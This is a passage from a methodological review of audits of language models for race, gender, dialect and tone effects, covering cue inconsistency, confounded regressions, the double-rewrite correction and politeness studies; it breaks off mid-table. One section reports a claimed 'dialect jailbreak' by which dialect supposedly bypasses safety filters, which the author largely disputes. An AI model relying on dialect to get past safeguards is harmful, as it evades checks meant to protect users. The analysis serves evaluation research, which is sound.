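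Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the view that race or sex is a trait with separate effects. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants were admitted but only 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would say that sex influences the choice of department, then hold department fixed to find the "direct" effect of sex on admission. This assumes modularity, which means that we can change one causal link without changing the others.

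Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular in this way. They argue that the higher number of men applying to mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category, not the product of a separate trait. They compare sex to being Catholic. It would be odd to "control for" belief in the resurrection while estimating the effect of Catholicism, because neither means the same thing without the other. An individual Catholic might never go to Mass, but Mass is still part of Catholicism. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about dialect, in which holding the grammar, vocabulary and spelling constant also holds the dialect constant.

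They also argue that discrimination depends on this social meaning. An admissions officer who turned away everyone with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this would not be discrimination in the sense that matters for race or sex, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers*, had already argued against measuring discrimination as a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people.

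Weinberger replies that a category can be socially constructed and still be testable through its signals. The high value people put on authentic paintings is a social fact, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. This method, which Weinberger calls signal manipulation, changes the signal to what it would be if the painting's status were different. Researchers can use the result to learn about the effect of authenticity on price, even though authenticity is more than a label.

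This approach stops working when there is no clear limit to which signals should change. After a 2016 US presidential debate, academics staged a play in which actors of the opposite gender copied Clinton's and Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have changed the smiling too, and then perhaps the posture, the jokes and much else. Weinberger concedes that the question of gender's effect has no clear causal meaning when the list is this open-ended.

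This concession keeps much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point, because someone has to decide which properties to change and which to hold fixed. An auditor of salary advice who gives every user the same degree and work history is treating those as legitimate grounds for pay, and the experiment can't justify that choice. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, since race often fails to meet the conditions for inferring causes. An auditor can withhold judgement and still measure the effect of a cue, because researchers can assign cues. A short prompt also has far fewer signals than a televised debate, and the auditor can read all of them. The difficulty is deciding what to conclude about race from the measured effect.

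### Four ways to signal the same group

If cues for race were interchangeable, different cues for the same group should lead to the same conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. Users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether someone's treatment of them was illegal. The models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a number. The team chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

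They signalled race in four ways. The first was a note in the model's stored memory that gave the user's first name, drawn from one of three published lists. The second was a similar note that described the user explicitly, for example as "a Black male". For the third, GPT-5 nano translated the whole question into African American English, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. The fourth was a past conversation between a chatbot and a Black or White person, taken from one of two collections and placed before the question. They tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

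For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue moved the answer from the no-cue answer, then correlated these shifts across questions. The shifts from different cue types for the same group had an average correlation of about 0.66. Dialect was the outlier, at about 0.49 with the other cues. When the same cue type was used for Black and White groups, the correlation was about 0.98. The pattern of shifts therefore depended much more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled.

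The models could have treated the groups differently despite the 0.98 correlation, because correlation ignores constant differences. If a model recommended exactly $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the two sets of shifts would still be 1. A high correlation is also unsurprising because the shifts include the effect of adding material to the prompt, whichever group it signals. The prompts for "Tyrone" and "Scott" both gain a memory note, and the past conversations made the prompts several times longer.

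The team looked for bias by dividing the average answer for Black-cued prompts by the average for White-cued prompts, separately for each cue, so a ratio of 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the race ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024, so whether the model appears to tell Black users less or more often than White users that the law is on their side depends on the cue.

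Some of the reversals are slight. GPT-5.2's salary ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018, so the low end is practically parity. All the race ratios in the study lie between 0.92 and 1.08. Differences in that range can still matter, since a ratio of 0.92 on a salary of $90,000 is a difference of $7,200.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how often an audit with only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues. For race, this happened in 32.4% of cases (23 of 71), and for gender in 22.6%. They interpret this as the share of audits that would get the direction wrong, which slightly overstates the finding, because there are three possible conclusions (favours Black users, parity, favours White users) and some of the disagreements are between parity and a small gap. The majority conclusion isn't necessarily right, either. Each of the three name lists counts as a separate cue,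 and their shifts correlate at about 0.99, so names contribute three nearly identical results to the count. That helps explain why the results for names rarely differed from the majority, while those for dialect differed in six of the nine combinations.

Dialect also differs from the other cues in its comparison group. For the others, the team compares a Black-cued prompt with a White-cued one, but the dialect ratio compares a translated prompt with the untouched original. The team justifies this by noting that LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 attribute nearly all unmarked prompts to White users. However, GPT-5.2 usually answers "Unknown" for such prompts.

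### What the model infers about the user

One possible reason for the disagreement is that some cues hardly signal race to the model. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by showing the models the cued prompts again and asking them to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. The table gives the percentage of Black-cued prompts for which each model classified the user as Black.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
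|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Past conversation (range over two collections) | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Weinberger's account requires a signal to track the category reliably for whoever receives it. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people before choosing names for their study, and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not see them as Black names. Given names from a list that includes both, GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user only 8.6% of the time. Past conversations barely work as signals. In one, a Black man asks about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Comparing such conversations by the writer's race measures something closer to a natural effect, because the groups may happen to talk about different things.

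The percentages probably understate how much the models pick up. The models were instructed to choose, when uncertain, whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the US population, so a name could raise a model's estimated probability that the user is Black from 10% to 45% without changing its answer from "White". The classification, like a model's ratings of politeness, may also not match whatever shapes the model's ordinary answers.

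Even so, a cue can influence the output without any measurable inference about race. OLMo2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in dialect. The cue therefore may not be a valid instrument for the model's inference, because an instrument must affect the output only through that inference.

### Why the regression is not a causal estimate

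Tonneau and colleagues then ran a regression for each model and task to see what predicts the answers. Each regression included the race the model inferred, the race the cue signalled, and the prompt's reading level in US school grades, and compared only different versions of the same question. In the table, the healthcare and legal figures are changes in the probability of a "yes", in percentage points. The inferred and cued columns compare Black with White, and the last column gives the change for each extra grade of reading level.

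| Model | Task | Inferred race | Cued race | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Healthcare | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| | Legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| | Salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo2-7B | Healthcare | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| | Legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| | Salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | Healthcare | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| | Legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| | Salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

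Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine regressions, and inferred race was significant in seven (all but those for GPT-5.2's healthcare and legal advice). In those seven, inferred race had a larger coefficient than cued race. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour aligns more closely with their guesses about the user than with the race in the cue. This describes the data correctly, but it doesn't establish that the guesses change the answers.

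The team assigned the cues but not the inferences, and a cue's wording may affect both the inference and the answer. Suppose we send one health question under 1,000 names, all strongly associated with Black Americans, and half of them sound old-fashioned. The model classifies the user as Black for 20% of the old-fashioned names and 4% of the modern ones. This inference about race has no effect on its advice, but it also infers that users with old-fashioned names are older, so it advises 90% of them to see a doctor, compared with 80% of the others.

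The model classifies 120 of these users as Black, 100 of whom have old-fashioned names. It sends 106 of the 120 (88.3%) to a doctor, compared with 744 of the other 880 (84.5%). A regression would therefore estimate that classifying a user as Black raises the chance of a "yes" by 3.8 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. Adding cued race to the regression wouldn't help, since it is the same for all 1,000 names.

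If a cue works partly by changing the model's inference, the coefficient on cued race does not measure the cue's total effect, because holding the inference fixed removes that part. The coefficient also doesn't reliably measure the cue's effect through other routes, because Black-cued prompts that the model classifies as White may differ in ways other than the cue from White-cued prompts that it classifies as White.

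The estimates also change a lot with the choice of controls. OLMo2's coefficient for inferred race in legal advice is −1.7 points without a control for reading level and +4.8 points with one. OLMo2 classified users as Black almost only when the prompt stated their race, so its coefficient mixes the effect of the inference with the effect of that cue's format. Cue type accounts for 45% of the variation in reading level, so controlling for reading level also partly controls for format. When the team added controls for length, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, LLaMA-3.1's coefficient in legal advice fell from 4 points to 0.4.

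The estimate changed most when the team analysed only the dialect prompts and stopped comparing versions of the same question. LLaMA-3.1 then recommended $11,057 *less* when it inferred a Black user, compared with $427 more in the main regression. But this analysis compares recommended pay across different jobs. The model may infer a Black user more often from descriptions of lower-paid jobs, so the pay would differ even if the inference had no effect.

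### Dialect against a stated profile

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared two cues, a stated profile and the dialect of the instruction, using a different kind of task. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B for a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences, based on Wikipedia, about gender, race, religion and politics. In the profile condition, the request began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The other profiles were White and Singaporean. In the dialect condition, the instruction was in African American English or Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), while the unfinished sentence stayed in standard English. The control condition had a standard English instruction and no profile.

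Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the task for 28.9% of prompts with the Black profile, 20.7% with the White and 18.8% with the Singaporean. The rate was 5.4% with African American English and 0.8% with Singlish. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect bypasses safety filters that stated identities trigger.

The control condition suggests a different explanation, because Gemma's failure rate there was only 4.5%. African American English did not lower the rate compared with an ordinary request. The profiles raised it, and even the White profile added 16 points. Of the failures, 97.8% were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, rather than policy refusals. A personal introduction may make the text look like the start of a conversation, so that an unfinished sentence seems like a mistake. Singlish is the exception, since its rate was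 below the control's.

That explanation doesn't cover the 8-point gap between the Black and White profiles, which differ by one word. Haq and Saldías also found 706 unfinished sentences that Gemma completed under some conditions but not others, so sentence difficulty can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that the stated race affects Gemma's response. The dialect results are harder to generalize because Haq and Saldías used only one instruction per dialect, and another writer's African American English might give a different rate.

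Both studies found that cues for the same group can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to score how negatively each response portrayed its subject, compared with the Wikipedia source. Relative to the White conditions, the Black profile lowered the score by 0.005 and African American English raised it by 0.006. Both effects are tiny, since the classifier's scores run from 0 to 1. The studies' results conflict on which cue matters more. Dialect was the cue that most often differed from the majority in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, but it made little difference to Gemma's failure rate. However, Tonneau and colleagues translated the whole question and measured the advice itself, not whether the model gave any.

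### What an auditor may conclude from one cue

The US Supreme Court said in 2020 that the test for discrimination in employment law is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). Swapping "White" for "Black" in a profile that states race comes close to this test. If the answers change by more than the sampling noise, an auditor may conclude that the model responds to the stated race on these prompts. Calling the difference bias also requires a judgement that race should not matter to the answer, which is easier to defend for a salary than for some medical questions. The result is weak evidence about how the model treats the many users who never state their race.

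If a model's answers change when prompts are rewritten in a dialect, this suggests that people who write in that dialect get different answers to the same questions. That can happen without the model inferring anything about the writer, so it isn't evidence that the model reacts to race.

Finding no difference in a model's behaviour across names is weak evidence that it treats users equally. Suppose treating a user as Black lowers the completion rate by 5 percentage points, and a Black-associated name makes the model treat the user as Black 10 percentage points more often than a White-associated name does. The names would then produce a gap of only half a percentage point, which a small audit would miss. The same model could still treat users very differently once they mention their race.

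Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, checking what else each one conveys, and reporting each cue's result and the range across cues instead of a pooled figure. Even a full set of these results only shows how the model responds to the cues. To say how much worse or better Black users fare as a group, an auditor also needs to know how often Black and White users actually send each cue, which prompts written for an experiment can't show.

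## Rewriting the prompt and correcting for unintended changes

A researcher with query access who wants to know whether politeness changes a model's replies will probably start by asking a language model to rewrite the prompts, perhaps with the instruction "make this polite and change nothing else". The researcher then sends both versions of each prompt to the model under study and averages the differences in output. If the rewriter followed the instruction perfectly, the two versions would differ only in politeness, and the average would be the effect of politeness alone. In practice, rewriters also fix typos, change the length and smooth the style.

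### What else a rewriter changes

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses in specified ways, such as "slightly more formal", and measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scored how far each rewrite strayed from the request on a scale from 0 (all of the change was in the requested direction) to 1 (none of it was). Even Llama-3.3 70B, the best performer in the main comparison, had a median score of 0.718. Each request named three properties, so part of this score comes from changing the right properties in the wrong proportions. Prompting strategies, including "don't change anything else", did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but took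 a lot of compute.

Researchers can also filter out bad rewrites. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase sentences in five ways, and human annotators checked 4,452 of the results. The quality was inconsistent, so the team built automatic filters and compared them with the annotators' judgements. Annotators accepted 93% of the formal rewrites that passed the filters and 83% of those in African American English, though none of the annotators had formal expertise in that dialect. They accepted only 43% of the rewrites meant to switch between active and passive voice. In these, the models often added synonyms or deleted content.

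A language model used as the checker can approve a rewrite that changes the meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether four model judges would reject a passage with an altered qualifier, such as "always" in place of "often". When the rest of the passage was reworded too, wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. In one case the judge's response mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. Adding a checklist greatly reduced the errors, but one judge still approved 19 of 80 altered passages.

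Unintended changes matter more when the effect being measured is small. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to audit model judges, derives a bound on the error that imperfect rewrites cause. The bound grows with the unwanted changes and shrinks as the intended signal gets stronger, so checks don't have to catch every unwanted change if the intended signal is strong. But the effects of tone are often small, so even minor side effects can outweigh them.

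### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) correct for side effects by rewriting every text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score replies as a stand-in for human preferences when developers train a language model, but it can also be applied to prompts.

Suppose a user writes "sumarize this contract, need main obligatons". A researcher asks a rewriter to make this polite and gets: "Could you please summarize this contract? I need the main obligations." The rewriter has also fixed two typos, so comparing the original with this rewrite mixes the effect of politeness with the effect of fixing typos. The researcher then asks for a curt version of the polite prompt and gets "Summarize this contract. I need the main obligations." Neither rewrite contains typos, so typos can't explain a difference in how the model responds to the two.

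Let x be the original prompt, x₁ its first rewrite, x₂ the rewrite of x₁, and μ the model's average output over repeated runs. Each difference below is the output with the feature minus the output without it.

| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Original has the feature | μ(x) − μ(x₁) | μ(x₂) − μ(x₁) |
| Original lacks the feature | μ(x₁) − μ(x) | μ(x₁) − μ(x₂) |

Averaging the double-rewrite differences over a group of original prompts estimates the isolated effect for that group. The group can be the originals that have the feature, those that lack it, or the whole collection. In the earlier table, the isolated effects for these three groups were −2, +4 and +1 points.

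### The two assumptions

To show when the correction works, Reber and colleagues divide the rest of the text into z, the part that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and e, the part that it might change, such as spelling. The variable a is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not.

The first assumption is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The distribution of e is the same whether the rewriter has added politeness or removed it. The side effects can vary between rewrites, as long as each is equally likely in both directions.

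The second assumption is additivity, which means that e contributes the same amount to the output whatever the values of a and z. We can then write the average output as f(a, z) + g(e). For a prompt that originally had the feature, the double-rewrite difference is

μ(x₂) − μ(x₁) = f(1, z) + g(e₂) − f(0, z) − g(e₁)

where e₁ and e₂ are the values of e after the first and second rewrites. Under the first assumption, g(e₁) and g(e₂) have the same average, so they cancel over many prompts. What remains is f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of the feature.

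Suppose the original prompts are curt and full of typos, and the rewriter always fixes the typos. The table gives completion rates for two imaginary models.

| | Curt, typos (original) | Polite, clean (first rewrite) | Curt, clean (second rewrite) | Polite, typos (nobody wrote it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| Model B | 60% | 67% | 65% | 70% |

For model A, politeness adds 2 points and clean spelling adds 5, and neither effect depends on the other feature. The single rewrite gives 67 − 60 = 7 points, the sum of both effects, while the double rewrite gives 67 − 65 = 2 points, the correct effect of politeness.

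For model B, politeness matters more when the spelling is bad, perhaps because "could you please" helps the model recognize a garbled message as a request. The true effect on the prompts people sent is 70 − 60 = 10 points. The double rewrite still gives 2, which is the effect of politeness on clean prompts. The single rewrite happens to be closer to the true effect. The first three columns are the same for both models, so the researcher can't tell from the rewriting data which model they have.

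With query access, the researcher can find out by putting the typos back into the polite prompt and running it, which fills in the last column. This only works for side effects that the researcher has noticed and can undo cleanly. A second rewrite is needed because not every side effect meets both conditions.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds a reason ("I have to sign it today") whenever it makes a request polite and deletes the reason whenever it makes one curt. If giving a reason raises the completion rate by 3 points, a double rewrite of model A's prompts would give an estimate of 5 points instead of 2. Researchers can check for this by comparing the polite and curt rewrites on length, number of sentences, stated reasons and anything else they can measure. But they would also have to decide whether a difference is a side effect or part of being polite.

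The assumption also fails if side effects build up. If each rewrite lengthens the text, x₂ will be longer than x₁. The resulting error has opposite signs for prompts that started polite and prompts that started curt. It cancels if the collection contains equal numbers of each and the build-up affects both groups equally, but most collections of real prompts are much less balanced.

One of the sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish shows a directional change. The original reply listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. The rewriter, which was supposed to make the sentiment negative, changed this to "is unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. The double rewrite therefore attributes the whole drop to sentiment, although the first rewrite also changed the reply's factual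 content.

### Evidence from reward models

Testing the method requires a feature whose true effect is known. Reber and colleagues used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, a review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives starting with a vowel an effect of −2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, which gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the team added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

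The second test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, which should be close to zero. The team selected about 9,000 reviews in varying proportions, so that the link between length and sentiment ranged from none to complete, with every positive review long and every negative one short. As the link strengthened, the raw difference between long and short reviews changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly small but became increasingly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

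A third test estimated the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's score while varying the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 replies. The double-rewrite estimate was again more stable than the others. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness. If the rewriter always adds detail when it makes a reply more helpful, the estimate could be stable and still wrong. The vowel test is the most convincing of the three, but it suits the method unusually well, since a rewriter changing the first word will probably treat both directions alike.

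The choice of method also changes conclusions about reward models in use. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the raw differences were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. Critics had accused one leading reward model of favouring long replies, and rival developers had built another partly to correct this. The improvement was smaller by the double-rewrite estimate than it first appeared. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

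### From reward scores to a model's replies

A reward model gives each text one score, but a language model's replies to the same prompt vary, so the researcher needs to run every rewrite several times or use enough prompts for the noise to average out.

Additivity is harder to defend for replies. A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so if clean spelling already brings it to 99%, politeness can add at most one percentage point. Small changes to a prompt can also change the task. Deleting "briefly" from a film review probably affects its score only slightly, but deleting it from a request can double the length of the reply and may change the effect of the polite wording.

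The rewriting model may also answer a text instead of rewriting it. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often did this when the text was phrased as a question, so they added an instruction not to. The risk is greater with prompts, since most of them are requests. Using the same model to rewrite the prompts and answer them is also risky, because it may respond unusually well to its own phrasing. For a similar reason, Chataigner and colleagues did not test the models they used for rewriting.

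Rewriting a text twice can also turn one that merely lacks the feature into one that has the opposite feature. Some of the texts that Reber and colleagues used had no clear sentiment but were labelled "negative". One asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size". After two rewrites, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size". Tone could change in a similar way. "Summarize this contract" is curt but not rude, and a rewriter asked to remove the politeness from a courteous version might produce something ruder than the original. The estimate would then be based on comparing polite prompts with rude ones, rather than with the curt prompts people actually send.

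Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, instead compare two rewrites, each made directly from the same original. They studied whether angrier posts on a Reddit forum about personal disputes lead readers to blame the writer more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an angrier version of each post and also rephrased the original without changing its level of anger. Side effects common to both rewrites should cancel, and with only one rewrite per version, they can't build up. But raising the anger may require heavier editing than rephrasing does, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may also make a post more toxic.

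CausalDANN is designed for cases where nobody can collect readers' reactions to the rewritten posts. It trains a classifier on the reactions to one set of texts and predicts the reactions to the other, while pushing the classifier to rely on characteristics that both sets share. This requires overlap between the two sets. In the anger study, where the outcome was the probability of blaming the writer, its estimate was off by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary classifier. A language model simulated the readers in that study. A researcher who can query the model being studied can run the rewritten prompt instead of predicting the response.

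### Politeness and the length of replies

The WildChat study by Alavi and colleagues, the largest tone experiment on real prompts, used single rewrites. Its main estimate, that politeness shortens GPT-4-Turbo's replies by about 14 tokens, comes from a regression that holds prompt length constant. Without that adjustment, the average difference is 12.4 tokens (483.4 for polite prompts and 495.7 for the others). It is smaller because polite prompts were 2 tokens longer on average, and longer prompts tended to get longer replies. A company predicting its bill needs the unadjusted figure, because its staff can't add "could you please" without making their prompts longer.

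A bigger concern is that the rewriter may have changed more than politeness. Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, so in the other 79.2% of pairs the polite version was the rewrite. Any tidying by the rewriter therefore appears mostly in the polite versions. Suppose that rewriting a prompt in either direction changes the reply's length by b tokens, apart from any effect of politeness. The plain difference is then the effect of politeness plus (0.792 − 0.208) × b, or 0.584b. If rewriting alone shortened replies by about 21 tokens, or 4%, it would produce the whole 12.4-token gap even if politeness had no effect.

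There is some evidence against this explanation. When the team put back the pairs they had excluded for large differences in length, many of which contained grammar repairs, the results remained consistent, whereas the gap should have grown if grammar repairs were responsible. The effect was also similar for prompts with an explicit "please" or "thank you" (16 tokens) and those with only implicit politeness (11 tokens), given the margins of error. Neither result rules out subtler smoothing that affects nearly every rewrite.

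The existing data could provide a better test without any new rewrites. The gap between the polite and curt versions equals the effect of politeness plus b for prompts that started curt, and the effect of politeness minus b for prompts that started polite. The simple average of the two gaps removes b if politeness and rewriting each have the same effect on both groups. A double rewrite would not require assuming that politeness affects both groups equally, but it would require one more rewrite and one more reply per prompt.

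Alavi and colleagues also asked 401 people to rate replies to 20 of the pairs on a seven-point scale. Replies to polite prompts averaged 5.26 and replies to the others 5.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. Replies to original and rewritten prompts did not differ significantly either. With so few pairs, these results rule out only large differences in quality.

Other studies found that ruder prompts get shorter replies, which seems to contradict this result. In the cooking simulations by Elsweiler and colleagues, impolite users typically got shorter replies than polite and engaged ones, but those users differ in more than manners, so the comparison is closer to a natural effect. In the exam-question experiment by Kumar and Dobariya, GPT-4o's shortest replies followed the three hostile openings, which all ask for speed or brevity. The rude one bans extra text, the very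 rude one forbids "useless commentary", and the threatening one demands an instant answer. These findings could all be true if politeness slightly shortens a reply and what often accompanies rudeness, such as impatience, shortens it much more.

### Rudeness and accuracy

Most of the accuracy studies avoid rewriters by adding a sentence before each exam question. The question stays unchanged, so the feature and its side effects are all in the added sentence.

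In the 2025 version of *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar used 50 multiple-choice questions that ChatGPT had generated, along with the answers. They wrote each question in five tones and ran each version ten times on ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness. When they reran the same questions on the same model in February 2026, the pattern disappeared.

| Accuracy (%) | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
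|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The first result was statistically significant, but the test compared the ten runs with each other, so it shows only that the gap was larger than the sampling noise for these 50 questions, not that it would appear with other questions. A gap of 4 percentage points is just two questions out of 50. Suppose that tone changed the answers to four questions, three in favour of rudeness and one against. If each of the four were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 62.5% of the time.

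The sentences also differed in more than tone. One of the rude ones told the model to "try to focus", which is an instruction as well as an insult. The neutral version had no added sentence, so comparing it with any other tone mixes the effect of the tone with the effect of adding a sentence. Every prompt, including the very rude ones, began with an instruction containing the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so the experiment compared polite prompts with prompts that started politely and then became insulting.

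In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) took their very polite and very rude sentences, along with the opening instruction, from that study and tested them on 1,446 exam questions in six subjects. They ran each version ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The very rude version scored lower than the neutral or very polite one in 27 of 36 comparisons, higher in five and the same in four. The differences were small, at most 3.2 percentage points. Of all 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. In three of the four, models did worse on philosophy or law questions with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini did worse on philosophy with a very polite prompt than with a neutral one.

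Cai and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the variation between questions, so their results are a better guide to how other questions would turn out. Across the three science subjects combined, GPT-4o mini scored 1.4 points higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.7). The 2025 result for ChatGPT-4o went in the opposite direction, but the models and questions differ, and repeating the earlier experiment did not reproduce its result, so there is little conflict to explain. For these models and this type of question, swapping one of these sentences for another probably changes average accuracy by a point or two at most.

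In the 2026 study, Dobariya and Kumar also found larger effects when they tested 570 exam questions with seven tones, adding flattery and threats. Accuracy ranged from 60.5% with flattery to 73.0% with politeness on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and from 71.2% with threats to 82.4% with a neutral prompt on ChatGPT-5-nano. But when they later gave the same two models 570 questions drawn in the same way, the range shrank from 12.5 points to 3.0 on Gemini and from 11.1 points to 0.8 on ChatGPT.

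The team had written new opening sentences of roughly equal length and had also instructed the models to show their reasoning step by step. If the instruction is responsible for the difference, tone interacts strongly with the rest of the prompt, and the double-rewrite correction fails under such an interaction when the rewriter also changes the rest of the prompt. If the new sentences are responsible, the earlier figures were largely effects of particular insults and compliments. Running both sets of sentences with and without the instruction would separate the two explanations without needing a rewriter.

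### Prompts that no rewriter can supply

To study the effect of tone, a researcher can generate many candidate rewrites, keep the polite and curt pairs that match best in length, clarity and content, and use double rewriting to reduce the remaining side effects. Better rewriters and checks would make this more effective.

The double-rewrite method can't estimate the effect of dialect while holding grammar, vocabulary and spelling constant. Under the instructions that Chataigner and colleagues gave their rewriters, turning "They are walking too fast" into African American English means dropping the "are", and rewriting in the other direction puts it back. The grammar therefore always changes with the direction of the rewrite, which by definition violates the method's first assumption. The second rewrite cancels any typo repairs but not the change in grammar, so the method estimates the combined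 effect of the dialect features.

Even when the researcher wants that estimate, the rewriter produces its own version of the dialect. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain model behaviour, compared model-written edits with texts produced by changing one cause in a simulated writing process and updating everything that depends on it. Explanations based on the edits did poorly because the edits followed rules of thumb about what should change instead of the process that produced the text. By the same reasoning, a prompt that a model has translated into African American English may not be what a speaker would have typed.

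A prompt cannot be in African American English without using any of the dialect's forms, so no rewriter, however good, can produce one. A rewriter asked for such a prompt will still return some text, and the resulting difference in the language model's output will look like any other estimate.

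## Adjusting for the rest of the text

Analysts often have prompts that people wrote, but no rewrites they trust. They can then use statistical adjustment to estimate the isolated effect from the original prompts, by comparing polite requests with curt ones whose remaining text is similar.

Lin and colleagues developed their version of this adjustment for texts with human readers. They assume that all confounding lies in the text, which is reasonable when researchers assign readers to texts at random. Resending logged prompts to a fixed model protects against confounding from outside the text in the same way, but using the original logged replies does not.

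### Regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator

Lin and colleagues write a text as X = {a(X), a^c(X)}. Here a(X) is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it does not, and a^c(X) is the rest of the text. Y is the output, such as whether the reply is complete.

Outcome regression predicts the output from both parts of the prompt. The prediction, g(a′, a^c(X)), is the average output for a prompt with feature value a′ and this remaining text. The analyst calculates it twice for each prompt, once as if the prompt were polite and once as if it were curt, and averages the difference:

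τ* = E[g(1, a^c(X*)) − g(0, a^c(X*))]

Here X* comes from the chosen distribution P*. In the earlier example, politeness hurts on easy requests and helps on hard ones. If difficulty is the only part of a^c(X) that matters, g is the four completion rates, and the formula gives the same +1 point for the whole collection.

Weighting needs no model of the output. It uses the probability that a prompt has the feature given the rest of its text, which statisticians call the propensity score. A polite prompt counts for more if similar prompts are usually curt. For an effect averaged over the whole collection, the weight is

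γ(a′, a^c(X)) = (2a′ − 1) / P(a(X) = a′ | a^c(X))

and the effect is τ* = E[γ(a(X), a^c(X)) Y]. The factor 2a′ − 1 equals 1 for polite prompts and −1 for curt ones, so the formula subtracts the curt average from the polite average.

Estimating the effect for the mix of requests that polite users send requires different weights. Every polite prompt gets 1 / P(a(X) = 1), and every curt prompt gets −P(a(X) = 1 | a^c(X)) / (P(a(X) = 0 | a^c(X)) × P(a(X) = 1)). The table shows both sets of weights for the example, without the minus signs.

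| | Prompts | Complete | Weight (whole collection) | Weight (polite users' mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, easy | 400 | 88% | 1.25 | 2 |
| Polite, hard | 100 | 66% | 5 | 2 |
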